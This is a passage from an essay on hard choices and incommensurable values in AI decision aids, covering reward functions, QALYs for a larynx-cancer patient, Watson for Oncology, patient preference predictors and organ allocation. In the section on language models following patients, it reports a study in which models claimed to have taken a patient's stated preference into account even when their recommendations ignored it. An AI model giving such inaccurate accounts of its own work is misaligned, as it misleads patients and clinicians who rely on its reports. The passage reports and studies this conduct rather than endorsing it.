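Goodman made a version of this argument in 2021. Engineers train a machine-learning system with an objective function, which reduces everything good or bad about a result to one number. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, many researchers accept what the computer scientist Rich Sutton calls the reward hypothesis. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Goodman adopts Chang's view that the options in a hard choice are on a par, and infers that the reward hypothesis fails whenever there is such a choice. The argument doesn't depend on parity, because people who think the options are incomparable can also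 accept premise 3. Dorr and colleagues, who deny that hard choices exist, would reject that premise.

The mathematics behind premise 2 comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed that a single utility function can represent someone's preferences among gambles if and only if those preferences meet four conditions. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains that one of these, completeness, requires *some* judgement about every pair of gambles. For the reward to depend only on the system's most recent experience, the preferences must also meet a fifth condition.

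*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that some goals may not meet the completeness condition, because virtues such as happiness and justice might be incomparable. It also cites Chang's point that every comparison needs a covering consideration. This point doesn't help much here, because a hard choice stays hard even after everyone has agreed on the covering consideration.

A goal can be impossible to write as a single reward of this kind even when it involves no hard choices. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that several methods of pursuing many objectives at once cannot be written as such a reward, except in degenerate cases. One of these methods is to maximise whichever objective is doing worst, a rule that ranks every pair of policies by their worst results. The theorem is therefore not evidence about hard choices, though it is easy to mistake it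 for that.

Goodman also thinks designers face hard choices of their own, such as how to define fairness. Suppose an algorithm that recommends job candidates ought to be fair to women and men. One definition requires a score to mean the same thing for both sexes, so that among candidates who score 70%, 70% of the women and 70% of the men turn out to be good. Another requires women who would be good at the job to get the same average score as men who would be. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that conditions like these generally conflict. Goodman concludes that some definitions of fairness are on a par, so people have to commit to one before a machine can apply it.

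The proof does not establish the full conclusion. Sahlgren and Laitinen, in *Computing Apples and Oranges?*, object that there may be reasons to prefer one definition, for example that fairness requires giving priority to the people who are worst off. Some of the conflicts also arise only because groups currently differ in ways that could change. Kleinberg and his co-authors showed that designers must give something up, but not that the choice is therefore hard. The small-improvement test is a better way to examine whether it is hard than a theorem about error rates.

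### What a ranking would have to look like

Sahlgren and Laitinen illustrate the problem using the example of a technology company that wants to hire an ethicist. Alex and Bill are academic philosophers, and Connie is a computer scientist who has worked on ethics in industry. The company's machine-learning system rates Alex at 0.90 and Bill at 0.89, perhaps because Alex has published one more paper. The recruiters wonder whether the system could rank Alex against Connie even in principle.

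Someone who denies that hard choices exist has no objection in principle to the ranking, provided that the company has defined what it wants and the model tracks it well. Someone who believes in parity needs a ranking with gaps, in which Alex is above Bill but neither above nor below Connie. Sahlgren and Laitinen also discuss Nien-hê Hsieh's view that some values are "clumpy", meaning that they come in grades, like student essays, and everything within a grade is exactly equal. This view keeps completeness, so a company could still rank candidates by sorting their scores into grades. The recruiters would have to decide where each grade ends, and if they put a boundary between 0.89 and 0.90, a single publication would still determine which candidate ranks higher.

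Parity would also be difficult for a machine to learn, as Laitinen and Sahlgren explain in their paper on robots. Radiotherapy can be on a par with each of two operations even though one operation is better than the other. So parity, unlike equality, doesn't carry over from one pair to the next, and a designer can't derive it from separate ratings of the treatments. The designer would need a new kind of data, in which good judges have labelled pairs of options as better, worse, equal or on a par.

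### Hard choices, ties and clear preferences

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, extends the argument to systems that keep their objectives separate. He argues that a system built as an optimiser can't tell a hard choice from a tie or a clear preference, which he calls the identification problem. A weighted sum fails because it presupposes completeness. The main alternative, Pareto optimisation, discards any option if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The remaining options are Pareto-optimal, which means that any alternative that is better on one objective is worse on another.

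Pareto optimisation would keep both treatments for the woman with the tumour, because each is better in one respect. Keeping both seems more honest than computing a total, but the method would also keep both options in the easy choice between thirty years with a hoarse voice and two months with a perfect one. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, where both options are also Pareto-optimal.

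The method can't identify ties either. Wang imagines a shopper who is offered three apples and four oranges, or one apple and seven oranges. She may like the two bundles equally, or she may find neither better and still not regard them as equal. Both bundles are Pareto-optimal in either case, because switching from one to the other means giving up some apples or some oranges. Wang grants that engineers use the method mainly to remove bad options and don't expect it to pick the best one, but he objects that no later step in the process distinguishes the shopper who likes the bundles equally from the one who doesn't.

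A model's uncertainty is an unreliable sign that a choice is hard. Engineers measure this uncertainty with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability evenly over the options and low when it puts most of it on one. A model that gives surgery and radiotherapy 50% each has higher entropy than one that gives them 10% and 90%. Wang argues that an even split can come from a lack of information, or from two options that really are equal, just as easily as from a hard choice. Conversely, if the surgeons in the training data nearly always operated, a model that imitates them will be confident about surgery, however hard the choice was for their patients.

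### Language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, seem to be a counterexample. When asked about the woman's treatment, one may reply that the choice is hard and explain what favours each side. Wang accepts this and criticises Goodman, who wrote before ChatGPT, and Chang for not dealing with it. But he doesn't think it solves the identification problem. He thinks a language model that recommends a treatment uses text prediction to play the part of someone choosing, and doesn't weigh objectives of its own. It can give good advice, but he doubts that it makes a choice at all.

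The distinction between advisers and choosers matters less to a hospital than to a decision theorist, because if doctors nearly always follow the model's advice, that advice settles the choice in practice, however the model works. Wang's other points are more useful to someone deciding whether to approve a model. Developers train these models to balance several aims, such as accuracy and harmlessness, but they use reward models that reduce the aims to one number, so they have made the trade-offs before any patient asks a question. Some developers also train on written principles. Spizzirri observes in *The Specification Trap* (2026) that an instruction to be helpful and harmless states the conflict between the two without resolving it.

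Wang also argues that no study has shown a language model identifying a hard choice. Most studies of how these models choose assume that a model either prefers one option or is indifferent, and studies of moral dilemmas look for conflicts between principles, which also occur in easy choices. A model could in theory learn to predict which choices people find hard, but few people know the difference between a hard choice, a tie and not being able to tell which option is better, so their labels would be unreliable. Wang adds that labels from a few trained experts would not represent the public.

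More recent experiments mostly fit his scepticism. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models lists of someone's preferences and asked about pairs that the lists left unranked. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave a definite answer anyway or reported that the input was faulty. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B made the opposite mistake and called pairs incomparable when the answer followed from the list. Asked which of two bundles of items the person would prefer, all four usually chose the bundle with the single best item, even if it held one item and the other held twenty. Adding "not enough information" as a possible answer helped Gemini, but led Claude to choose it even when there was enough. These puzzles involve missing information and don't directly test conflicts of value, and newer models may do better,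 but a model that can't reliably detect a gap in a list is unlikely to be good at detecting a hard choice.

In a study of kidney allocation, Dickerson and colleagues found that people went against the majority's choice in about 17% of their answers, while the models did so in between 0.2% and 6%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers asked one model the same questions sixty times and compared its answers with those of many different people. Further training on a small set of human decisions made the models express indecision more often, though still not as people do. Such training teaches a model how often people flip a coin without showing it which of them faced a hard choice.

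Language models sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Researchers usually treat this as noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, studied seven models on four tasks and found that a mixture of several rankings often explained the inconsistencies better. This partly resembles Rabinowicz's account of hard choices, in which more than one ordering is permissible, but following different rankings on different occasions isn't the same as judging that neither option is better.

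### Tools that only predict

A calculator that gives the woman her chance of survival after each treatment doesn't rank the treatments, so the argument from completeness doesn't apply to it. When engineers train a model to predict survival, the objective function measures the size of the model's errors, so it puts errors rather than treatments on a single scale. Goodman sometimes writes as if the argument applied to machine learning in general, since all training uses an objective function. But he equates that function with a person's utility only where an algorithm is meant to serve that utility, for instance by recommending the best alternative.

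A hospital can therefore approve a good calculator without taking a position on hard choices, but it should still check what the calculator leaves out. If the woman gets a precise figure for survival and nothing about speech, she may give survival more weight just because it has a number. The reply also fails once somebody adds a threshold. When a model reports only "high risk" instead of a figure such as 30%, whoever set the threshold has already made the judgement about mistakes that the doctor or judge would otherwise make.

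### Weights as decisions

A hospital board might admit that *w* has no true value and still set it at 0.8, so that patients in similar situations get the same recommendation. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour likewise sets a common rule without measuring exactly how much a child's safety is worth against a driver's time. Wang describes the same attitude among engineers who build self-driving cars, who add up safety, comfort, progress and energy use with weights that they tune in test scenarios. He calls this "pragmatic, not normative", because no one claims that the weights express a defensible ethical judgement.

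This is a good reply. On this view, hard choices exist, but a number need not misdescribe them, and someone is responsible for the weight. Wang imagines ethics experts who agree on every value and are certain that several weightings are permissible. They could pick one for practical reasons without pretending to have discovered it.

Laitinen and Sahlgren object to programming a commitment into a machine. They argue that the machine then no longer represents the choice as hard, because its settings make one option better. A board that remembers choosing those settings need not worry about this, but a doctor who joins the hospital later will see only a recommendation. They also doubt whether designers have the standing to commit anyone else. Someone who rigs a voting machine, for example, has power over the result but doesn't vote on the citizens' behalf.

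Their other objection is that a commitment creates new hard cases, as the firm's tool shows. Suppose the board compares the two treatments and chooses surgery. That decision implies only that *w* is above 0.75. If the programmer enters 0.8, the tool will switch to radiotherapy once radiotherapy's survival rating rises from 0.6 to just over 0.65. If the programmer enters 0.9, it won't switch until the rating passes about 0.73. The programmer's choice therefore determines which treatment the tool recommends when the rating is 0.7, a case the board never discussed. A weight can record the board's decision, but an exact weight also settles many cases that nobody decided. A board that relies on this reply should look at the cases near the tipping point before it approves the number.

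### Trade-offs that people make

If the woman chooses radiotherapy, she acts as if *w* were below 0.75. Likewise, a judge who sends the burglar to prison gives up some of the burglar's chance of recovery to punish him. Defenders of scoring can say that everyone who chooses trades one value for another, and that a formula at least makes the trade explicit and consistent.

They are right about the openness. A judge's trade-offs are hard to inspect, and they may vary from one defendant to the next for no good reason. But a choice doesn't show that the person had a weight. Wang gives three possible explanations for his choosing a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona. He may prefer Lisbon, he may find neither city better and pick one arbitrarily, or he may begin without a preference and form one by thinking it over. All three produce the same record, so a system that learns from the record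 can't tell them apart.

The usual way of collecting data makes this worse. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that developers who align AI systems with human values generally make people state a preference between two options and don't let them answer that the options are incomparable. The resulting data look complete because people could not give any other answer. McElfresh and colleagues found that people's choices shifted when they could.

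Goodman makes a similar objection to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should start out uncertain about human values and learn them by watching what people choose. Goodman thinks people may not have a complete set of values to learn. He cites psychologists who found that people often construct their preferences while answering, so they can rank two things one way when choosing between them and the opposite way when pricing them. This evidence is weaker than he suggests, because people who contradict themselves may be confused, and a reversal between choosing and pricing doesn't show that neither option was better. It does show that a weight inferred from one kind of question may differ from a weight inferred from another.

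The woman who chooses radiotherapy can say afterwards that surgery would have been just as reasonable, and another patient with the same figures can choose surgery. But if the hospital turns her choice into *w* = 0.7 and applies that weight to the next patient, it treats something she was free to decide as a finding about the treatments.

### Optimising without a complete ranking

The last reply is that the argument's first premise is false. Economists have long known that a system can search for good options without a single objective. Robert Aumann developed a theory of utility without completeness in 1962, as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* acknowledges. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) uses a framework from the philosopher Isaac Levi. In it, someone committed to both compassion and honesty can rank actions by each value but may not know how much of one justifies a loss of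 the other, or may refuse to fix a rate. She can still have reason to examine her options more closely, because one way of carrying out an action may turn out better on both values.

Wang's claim that the concept of optimality conflicts with hard choices is true if "optimal" means at least as good as every other option. Sen's weaker standard requires only that no available option be better, and a system can meet it while searching among options that it can't fully rank. Wang himself sketches a design that would flag hard choices. The argument from completeness therefore succeeds against tools that reduce everything to one number, including a great many of those on sale, but it doesn't show that every possible optimiser must fail.

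When the search ends with two options left, a decision still has to be made. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* lets a person have several competing utilities and assumes that she takes a given alternative unless the proposed act is better. In the larynx case, with surgery as the proposal and radiotherapy as the alternative, such a rule would give the patient radiotherapy. Swapping the two would give her surgery, so whoever chose which treatment to list as the proposal would determine which one she received.

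Spizzirri argues that methods of this kind only "defer commensuration". When the time comes to act, the system must apply a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a human. He considers asking a human impractical because people can't be available for every decision an autonomous system makes. This is a serious problem for a self-driving car, which may have only seconds to consult its passenger, but a much smaller one for a hospital, where treatment for cancer of the larynx takes days or weeks to arrange and doctors have time to ask the patient.

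## Choosing a treatment for one patient

A doctor who has weeks to consult the woman with the larynx tumour can ask what she values early enough to shape the recommendation, or can wait and ask her to respond to a recommendation that someone else has worked out. If the doctor waits, several people may already have made value judgements on her behalf.

| Step | In the larynx case | Judgement about values |
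|---|---|---|
| List the treatments | Surgery or radiotherapy | Which options are worth offering |
| Estimate the outcomes | 54 or 41 in 100 alive after five years | Little, beyond how much uncertainty to tolerate |
| Choose what to report | Survival, speech, perhaps swallowing | Which outcomes matter, and over what period |
| Value the outcomes | How good a year without a larynx is | How much speech counts against survival |
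| Combine them | Multiply and add | Whether a gain in one can make up for a loss in the other |
| Recommend | Put the highest total first | Whether one ranking suits every patient |

A new treatment can make a choice easier. In the early 1990s, a trial by the US Department of Veterans Affairs compared surgery plus radiotherapy with chemotherapy followed by radiotherapy. According to Forastiere (2003), 68% of patients in each group were alive after two years, and 64% of those who had the non-surgical treatment kept their larynx.

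An aid helps most with estimating outcomes. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) describes a method that uses a general-purpose language model, rather than a specially trained one, to estimate how long a cancer patient is likely to live. The method's accuracy varied between cancer types and between institutions, and the researchers didn't check whether it was worse for some demographic groups. A hospital can look for such errors by tracking its own patients' outcomes.

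Choosing which estimates to report takes some judgement. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer. Surgery offered these patients better five-year survival than radiotherapy but carried an immediate risk of death. Many were averse to that risk, enough that radiotherapy appeared to be the better treatment for several of them. A tool that reports only five-year survival would omit the difference in immediate risk, which mattered most to these patients.

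Wording also affects which treatment people prefer. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) found that people were more attracted to surgery, relative to radiation, when they heard the chance of living instead of the chance of dying. The woman's doctor can say that 54 in 100 patients are alive five years after the operation or that 46 have died. The doctor should probably say both, since both are true.

### Turning a patient's view into a number

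Decision analysts value outcomes by giving each state of health a utility, a number on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0. They have two standard ways to get that number from a patient.

In the standard gamble, the patient compares the certainty of living in some state, such as without a larynx, with a gamble that gives her full health with probability *p* and immediate death otherwise. The interviewer varies *p* until the patient finds the two equally good. Full health has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, so the gamble has a utility of *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, and so does the state. Someone who would accept at most a 20% risk of death to get her larynx back gives life without it a utility of 0.8.

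The time trade-off replaces the risk of death with a shorter life. The patient compares *t* years in the state with *x* years in full health, and the interviewer varies *x* until she finds the two equally good. The utility is then *x*/*t*. The two methods can give different numbers for the same person, because her answers to the gamble also depend on how she feels about risk.

Multiplying years of life by utility gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. To work this out for the woman, an analyst needs her average survival after each treatment. If the risk of death were the same every year, a five-year survival rate *S* would mean an average survival of 5/(−ln *S*) years. That is about 8.1 years after surgery and 5.6 after radiotherapy. (Real risks change over time, so this is only a rough conversion.) Suppose she says that ten years without a larynx are worth six in full health, and that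 ten years after radiotherapy are worth nine. Then:

- Surgery gives 8.1 × 0.6 ≈ 4.9 QALYs.
- Radiotherapy gives 5.6 × 0.9 ≈ 5.0 QALYs.

Radiotherapy wins by a fraction. If she had said six and a half years instead of six, surgery would have won with 5.3.

Using other people's utilities can reverse the result. *Chemoradiotherapy but Not Radiotherapy Alone for Larynx Preservation in T3* cites average utilities for a good outcome of 0.56 after removal of the larynx and 0.64 after chemotherapy with radiotherapy. With these numbers, surgery yields 4.5 QALYs and radiotherapy 3.6, even though the woman's own answers favour radiotherapy. The comparison is inexact because she can't have chemotherapy, but a tool with average utilities built in would not detect that hers differ.

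The same source gives utilities of 0.32 and 0.33 for poor outcomes after the two treatments. The difference in utility between a good and a poor outcome is therefore several times larger than the difference between the treatments. She should hear how likely she is to swallow and breathe well after each treatment before anyone presses her to say how much she values her voice.

Generic questionnaires can miss a larynx patient's problems with speech and swallowing. *Survival-weighted quality of life profiles*, which followed 1,576 people treated for cancers of the larynx and lower throat, estimated that they would live 7.8 years on average, or 7.0 QALYs, which implies an average utility of about 0.9. Yet the same patients could expect 6.2 years of trouble with swallowing and 5.6 years of trouble with speech. One likely reason for the high utility is that the researchers used the EQ-5D, a standard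 form that covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and mood, but doesn't directly cover speech or swallowing.

### When no number is the right one

Both methods assume that the patient will reach a point where she finds the alternatives equally good. If her choice is hard, she may never reach it. She might judge ten years without a larynx clearly better than five years in full health and clearly worse than eight, but find neither option better when the time in full health is between five and a half and seven and a half years. Seven years in full health are better than six, yet she judges neither six nor seven better than the ten years without a larynx. This is another form of the small-improvement test.

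The form still accepts only one number. An interviewer who enters the midpoint of the woman's range, 0.65, gets a recommendation for surgery, and one who enters 0.6 gets a recommendation for radiotherapy. Across her whole range, surgery is worth between 4.5 and 6.1 QALYs, which includes radiotherapy's 5.0. As in the firm's weighted sum, the single number leaves out her judgement that neither treatment is better.

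A range doesn't always make the choice hard, though. If she were undecided only between six and a half and eight years, surgery would come out ahead at every value, with between 5.3 and 6.5 QALYs. Decision analysis would be useful here because it would show her that her indecision about the exact worth of her voice doesn't affect the choice.

QALYs also treat every year as interchangeable. A woman who wants to speak at her daughter's wedding next spring may care more about the coming year than about three later ones. An analyst could give that year extra weight, but would first have to know about the wedding.

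### Healthy volunteers and former patients

McNeil and colleagues based their speech study on expected utility theory, which multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability. They used this analysis, rather than a count of real treatment decisions, to estimate that about one in five of their 37 volunteers, or about seven people, would choose radiation. Given sampling error alone, the true proportion could be anywhere from a tenth to a third.

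A 1982 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* objected that none of McNeil and colleagues' subjects had cancer of the larynx. People with such a disease are often anxious or depressed, which the letter argued would affect their decisions. The objection limits what the study can show about patients, but it doesn't show whether more or fewer of them would give up survival for speech, or that the preferences of frightened people don't count.

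In *Treatment Priorities in Patients With a History of Laryngeal Cancer*, Upton, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) asked 151 people who had already been treated to imagine a new diagnosis and make 15 choices between treatments. The treatments varied in seven features, including lifespan and swallowing. They used the choices to estimate a utility for each level of each feature, then measured a feature's importance as the gap in utility between its best and worst levels, divided by the sum of all seven gaps. Swallowing was the most important at 25.7%, followed by lifespan at 21.5% and cure at 14.0%, while voice scored only 9.2%.

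In an earlier study of healthy people by members of the same team, voice came second, behind lifespan. Former patients may have found a damaged voice easier to live with than they feared, and a feeding tube harder. But these were survivors with no sign of recurrence, and only one of the 42 who had had T3 tumours was treated with radiotherapy alone, the treatment her doctors are offering.

The percentages also depend on the levels the researchers chose. The worst level for swallowing was taking all food through a tube, while the worst level for voice still allowed speech by other means. If the survey had included complete loss of speech, voice would probably have scored higher. A firm that used 9.2% as the weight of speech in its tool would also be adopting the researchers' choice of levels.

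Other studies report figures different from one in five. Upton and colleagues cite work by Laccourreye in which 63% of patients at a general ear, nose and throat clinic and 57.6% of ear, nose and throat specialists would give up some chance of cure to keep their larynx. The questions differed, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but none of the studies gives a figure that a hospital could apply to its next patient.

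### The dispute over Watson for Oncology

IBM marketed Watson for Oncology to hospitals as a system that used a cancer patient's record to rank the possible treatments. Oncologists at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained it. It displayed recommended treatments in green, those for the doctor to consider in amber and those to avoid in red.

The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argued that systems like Watson threaten shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient choose together. Watson ranked treatments by disease-free survival, which is not every patient's first priority. Doctors and patients might also take the ranking for the right answer without noticing the value judgement in it. Di Nucci's *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* quotes her objection to discussing a patient's values only "as a reaction to an already ranked list". In the larynx case, Watson might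 have shown surgery in green and radiotherapy in amber, and the woman would then have had to argue for keeping her voice when surgery was already ranked first.

Di Nucci replied that McDougall had confused machine learning with AI, but that distinction doesn't affect whose values set the ranking. He also argued that machine learning could take account of each patient's values better than overworked oncologists do. He may be right, but in saying so he concedes that a ranking should reflect those values. McDougall wanted this too, and proposed a system whose rankings change with the patient's goals. In *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019), she answered that she had never predicted a technological apocalypse, and that such systems bring both risks and opportunities for shared decisions.

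Di Nucci's most serious reply is that Watson gave evidence-based advice, while the doctor and patient still made the decision. Doctors presented patients with ranked options long before computers, so if ranking is a problem, it isn't a new one. Di Nucci even worried that adding the patient's point of view could make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical.

This reply would work for a table of survival rates and side effects, but no medical evidence shows that a ranking for this woman should put survival first. Di Nucci's worry about opacity is a reason to keep the evidence separate from the ranking, but it doesn't justify presenting a ranking by survival as a medical conclusion.

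In *Ethics of medical AI*, Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020) came much closer to McDougall's view. They kept the distinction between supporting a decision and making it, but wrote that IBM's choice of disease-free survival turned a contested goal into the default. They also warned that designers tend to choose a goal because they can measure it.

Watson may not have ranked treatments by survival. The ASCO Post's *How Watson for Oncology Is Advancing Personalized Patient Care* says that Watson ranked them by the strength of the supporting evidence, as curated at Memorial Sloan Kettering. Such a ranking still favours treatments that researchers have studied heavily and whichever outcomes their trials measured. A treatment that preserves speech could rank low only because nobody had run a large trial of it.

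Tests of Watson measured its agreement with doctors, so they didn't address McDougall's question. Di Nucci and colleagues report agreement of 96.4% for lung cancer and 81.0% for colon cancer in an Indian study, 83% overall in a Thai one, and only about 40% in studies from South Korea. The Indian and Thai studies counted a case as agreement if the doctors' choice was anywhere in the green or amber group. IBM funded one of them and employed some of the people who wrote the other. Even if Watson had agreed with oncologists perfectly, its recommendations would have given survival too much weight wherever the oncologists gave it more weight than their patients did.

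Watson's commercial troubles had little to do with this dispute. South Korean hospitals that tried it decided against adopting it, as did Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, partly because its recommendations too rarely matched those of local doctors. In 2018 journalists reported that IBM's internal documents described some of Watson's advice as unsafe and incorrect. The business news site Verdict reports that, as of 2021, IBM's healthcare division, Watson Health, made no profit on about $1 billion of revenue. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell the division's data and products to Francisco Partners, according to AuntMinnie's *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*.

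### Whether language models follow the patient

Doctors can now ask a language model the same question and tell it in a sentence what the patient cares about. This looks like the flexible system that McDougall wanted, but it works only if that sentence changes the recommendation in the right direction.

In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested how four models responded to patients' stated preferences, using two cases drawn from the notes of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and the other had chest discomfort. Each model received each case once with no stated preference and twelve times with a statement from the patient, for instance that quality of life mattered more than length of life. Each time, the model recommended a course of action and rated how aggressive it was, from 1 to 5.

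The models' ratings differed when the patient stated no preference. GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3.0, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro each averaged 2.0. Judging by these ratings, a patient who says nothing about her values would get bolder or more cautious advice depending on which model her hospital uses.

All four models changed their ratings only slightly when the patient stated a preference. Basu measured each change as |*a* − *a*₀|/4, where *a*₀ is the rating with no stated preference, *a* is the rating with one, and 4 is the largest possible change. The averages ran from 0.13 for Gemini to 0.27 for DeepSeek, or from about half a point to just over one point. The paper also describes this as 3 to 7% of the largest possible change, but by its own index the figure is 13 to 27%. When a stated preference should have raised or lowered the rating, DeepSeek's rating moved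 in the right direction every time and Gemini's did 62.5% of the time.

In every trial with a stated preference, the model's output included a statement that it had acknowledged the preference, even when its rating moved the wrong way or not at all. An approver therefore can't rely on a model's statement that it is taking a patient's wishes into account. Asking GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before answering made its ratings slightly less responsive. Asking it to score each treatment on several criteria raised the share of moves in the right direction from 50% to 62.5%, but only one case was tested. None of the six methods that Basu tried produced a statistically significant gain.

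These results come from a small pilot. Each model was given each version of a case once and rated how aggressive its own recommendation was, no doctor checked the ratings, and newer models have appeared since. A large shift in the recommendation also isn't always right. If one treatment is much better by any reasonable standard, a model should still recommend it to a patient who says she dislikes side effects.

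The setting described in a prompt can also affect a language model's advice. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) finds that models tend to put equal distribution of resources above benefit to the patient, and that their priorities depend heavily on who is making the decision. The odds that a model would put the patient's welfare first were about 3.5 times as high when the prompt named a medical team instead of a committee, though the margin of error runs from 1.25 to 9.6. A transplant committee is right to consider fairness between patients, but the woman choosing between surgery and radiotherapy isn't competing with anyone, so the advice she gets shouldn't change because the hospital's instructions to the model mention a committee.

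A patient's statement must also favor one side to steer a model. Each statement Basu used did so firmly, such as by putting quality of life over length. A woman with a hard choice would say that she badly wants to live and badly wants to keep her voice, and that neither treatment seems better. An ideal model might then leave its assessment unchanged and help her think, but it would score zero on Basu's index.

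### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

If the woman were unconscious, nobody could ask her which treatment she wanted. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people leave no advance directive, a document stating which treatments they would want, and that existing directives often don't cover the situation that arises. A surrogate, usually a close relative, then has to decide, normally by trying to choose what the patient would have chosen.

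In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed the patient preference predictor, a statistical aid for estimating which treatment an unconscious patient would want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains how it would work. Researchers would survey many people about their age, education, religion, health and attitudes, and ask what treatment they would want in various imagined situations. A model would learn which characteristics go with which preferences. Doctors would then enter a patient's characteristics and get the probability that she would want a given treatment.

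A newer version, the personalised patient preference predictor, would be a language model trained further on the patient's own digital footprint, such as her social media posts. This answers an objection that *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes, that a decision about someone's body should reflect her own values and not how people of her age, race or income usually choose. But few people discuss feeding tubes online, and those who did would also be the most likely to have told their families what they wanted, so their families would need a model least.

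The case for predictors rests largely on how poorly surrogates predict patients' wishes. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that even close relatives are rarely more than 68% accurate. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* says that surrogates do no better than chance, which is hard to reconcile with 68% if the question has two answers. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* makes the narrower and more plausible claim that estranged relatives, friends and court-appointed surrogates often do no better than chance. All these figures also need a baseline. If 70% of patients would refuse a treatment, someone who knows nothing about any of them can be right 70% of the time by always guessing "refuse".

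There is less evidence about how accurately algorithms predict patients' preferences. Rid and Wendler expected that, for an average person, their predictor would be at least as accurate as surrogates. But *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, which favours using AI here, concedes that research hasn't yet shown how AI's predictions compare with those of surrogates. The predictions are difficult to test because researchers can check them against what healthy people say about an imagined illness, but not against what an unconscious patient wants now. The same article cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that nobody could have predicted.

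Aiming for the highest accuracy would also put patients with less common preferences at a disadvantage. Suppose a model has identical data on 100 unconscious patients, 60 of whom would have chosen radiotherapy and 40 surgery. The most accurate policy is to give all of them radiotherapy, which matches the choices of 60. Giving each patient a 60% chance of radiotherapy and a 40% chance of surgery would match only 52 on average. A hospital that aims for accuracy would therefore never give surgery to the 40 who would have chosen it.

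The data may also reflect something other than preferences. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the US are less likely to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly for cultural reasons and partly because of historical mistrust of medicine. A predictor trained on those orders would learn the pattern but not the reasons for it, so it could treat a patient's fear that doctors might give up on her too soon as a wish for every possible treatment.

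### A choice the patient never made

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates two parts of the standard that surrogates follow: a factual question about what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim that everyone should act on the answer. A predictor can help only with the factual question, and someone still has to defend the moral claim.

Defenders of personalised predictors have a good argument for using them anyway. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out that surrogates often find these decisions very stressful and hard to get right, and that in many cases no option is medically superior, so the choice depends on how this patient would weigh the outcomes. Without a prediction, the patient still has no say, and a frightened relative has to decide, also by guessing what she would want.

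But when no option is medically superior, there may be no fact about which one the woman would have chosen. If she would have found neither treatment better, she could have chosen either, and more data about her won't reveal which. On Chang's view, she might have committed herself to one of them, but she never did. A predicted 55% chance that she would have chosen radiotherapy wouldn't show whether she would have found neither better, because a near-even split can also come from missing information or from disagreement among people like her.

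So the prediction can inform a surrogate's choice, but it can't count as the patient's own. It is most useful when nearly everyone with her known values would choose the same way. If nearly all of them would refuse an operation, her surrogate has a strong reason to refuse it. If they would be split about evenly, the surrogate may choose either treatment without betraying her, but would be wrong to tell the family that the prediction showed what she wanted. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* suggests a better use of the technology, which is to help people make their own choices. For the woman, that would mean talking to her before an operation about what should happen if she can't speak afterwards.

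### What the aid may settle

An aid may settle questions of fact if someone has checked its estimates on similar patients. It may also remove any treatment that is worse than another in some respect and better in none, but the result depends on which outcomes it compares. An aid that compares only survival and speech might discard a treatment the patient would have chosen because it let her swallow normally or live at home. She should see the list of outcomes before the aid removes anything.

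The tool must not decide how much survival a patient should give up to keep her speech, or fill in an average if she hasn't said. If she gives a range and the same treatment comes out ahead across all of it, the tool may tell her so, because the result rests on her judgement. If the better treatment changes within that range, she still has to choose, and a more precise calculation won't settle the choice.

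Some patients don't want to choose their own treatment. Upton and colleagues cite research in which people with head and neck cancer often just wanted "to do something" and trusted their doctor to decide what. A patient may trust a decision aid's ranking of treatments in the same way. If she knows that the ranking puts survival first and asks her doctor to follow it, the doctor can legitimately do so because she has authorized it. She has given no such authorization if a hospital makes the same ranking its default without asking her.

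## Ranking patients for a donated organ

When several patients need the same donated lungs, the patient ranked second may die before another pair arrives, and no patient can consent to a ranking on behalf of the others. Surgeons also have only hours to act. Transplant services therefore rank patients with a formula set in advance, and some publish its weights.

### The American lung score

Until March 2023, donated lungs in the United States went first to patients within 250 nautical miles of the donor. Within that circle, a score ranked patients, giving the risk of dying on the waiting list twice the weight of survival after a transplant. A patient 248 nautical miles away could receive lungs ahead of a sicker patient 252 nautical miles away.

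The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules, replaced the circle with a score out of 100. According to OPTN's *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (2022), the change aimed to remove rigid boundaries, consider each patient as a whole, and follow federal regulations and the network's ethical goals. OPTN changed the score's weights in 2026.

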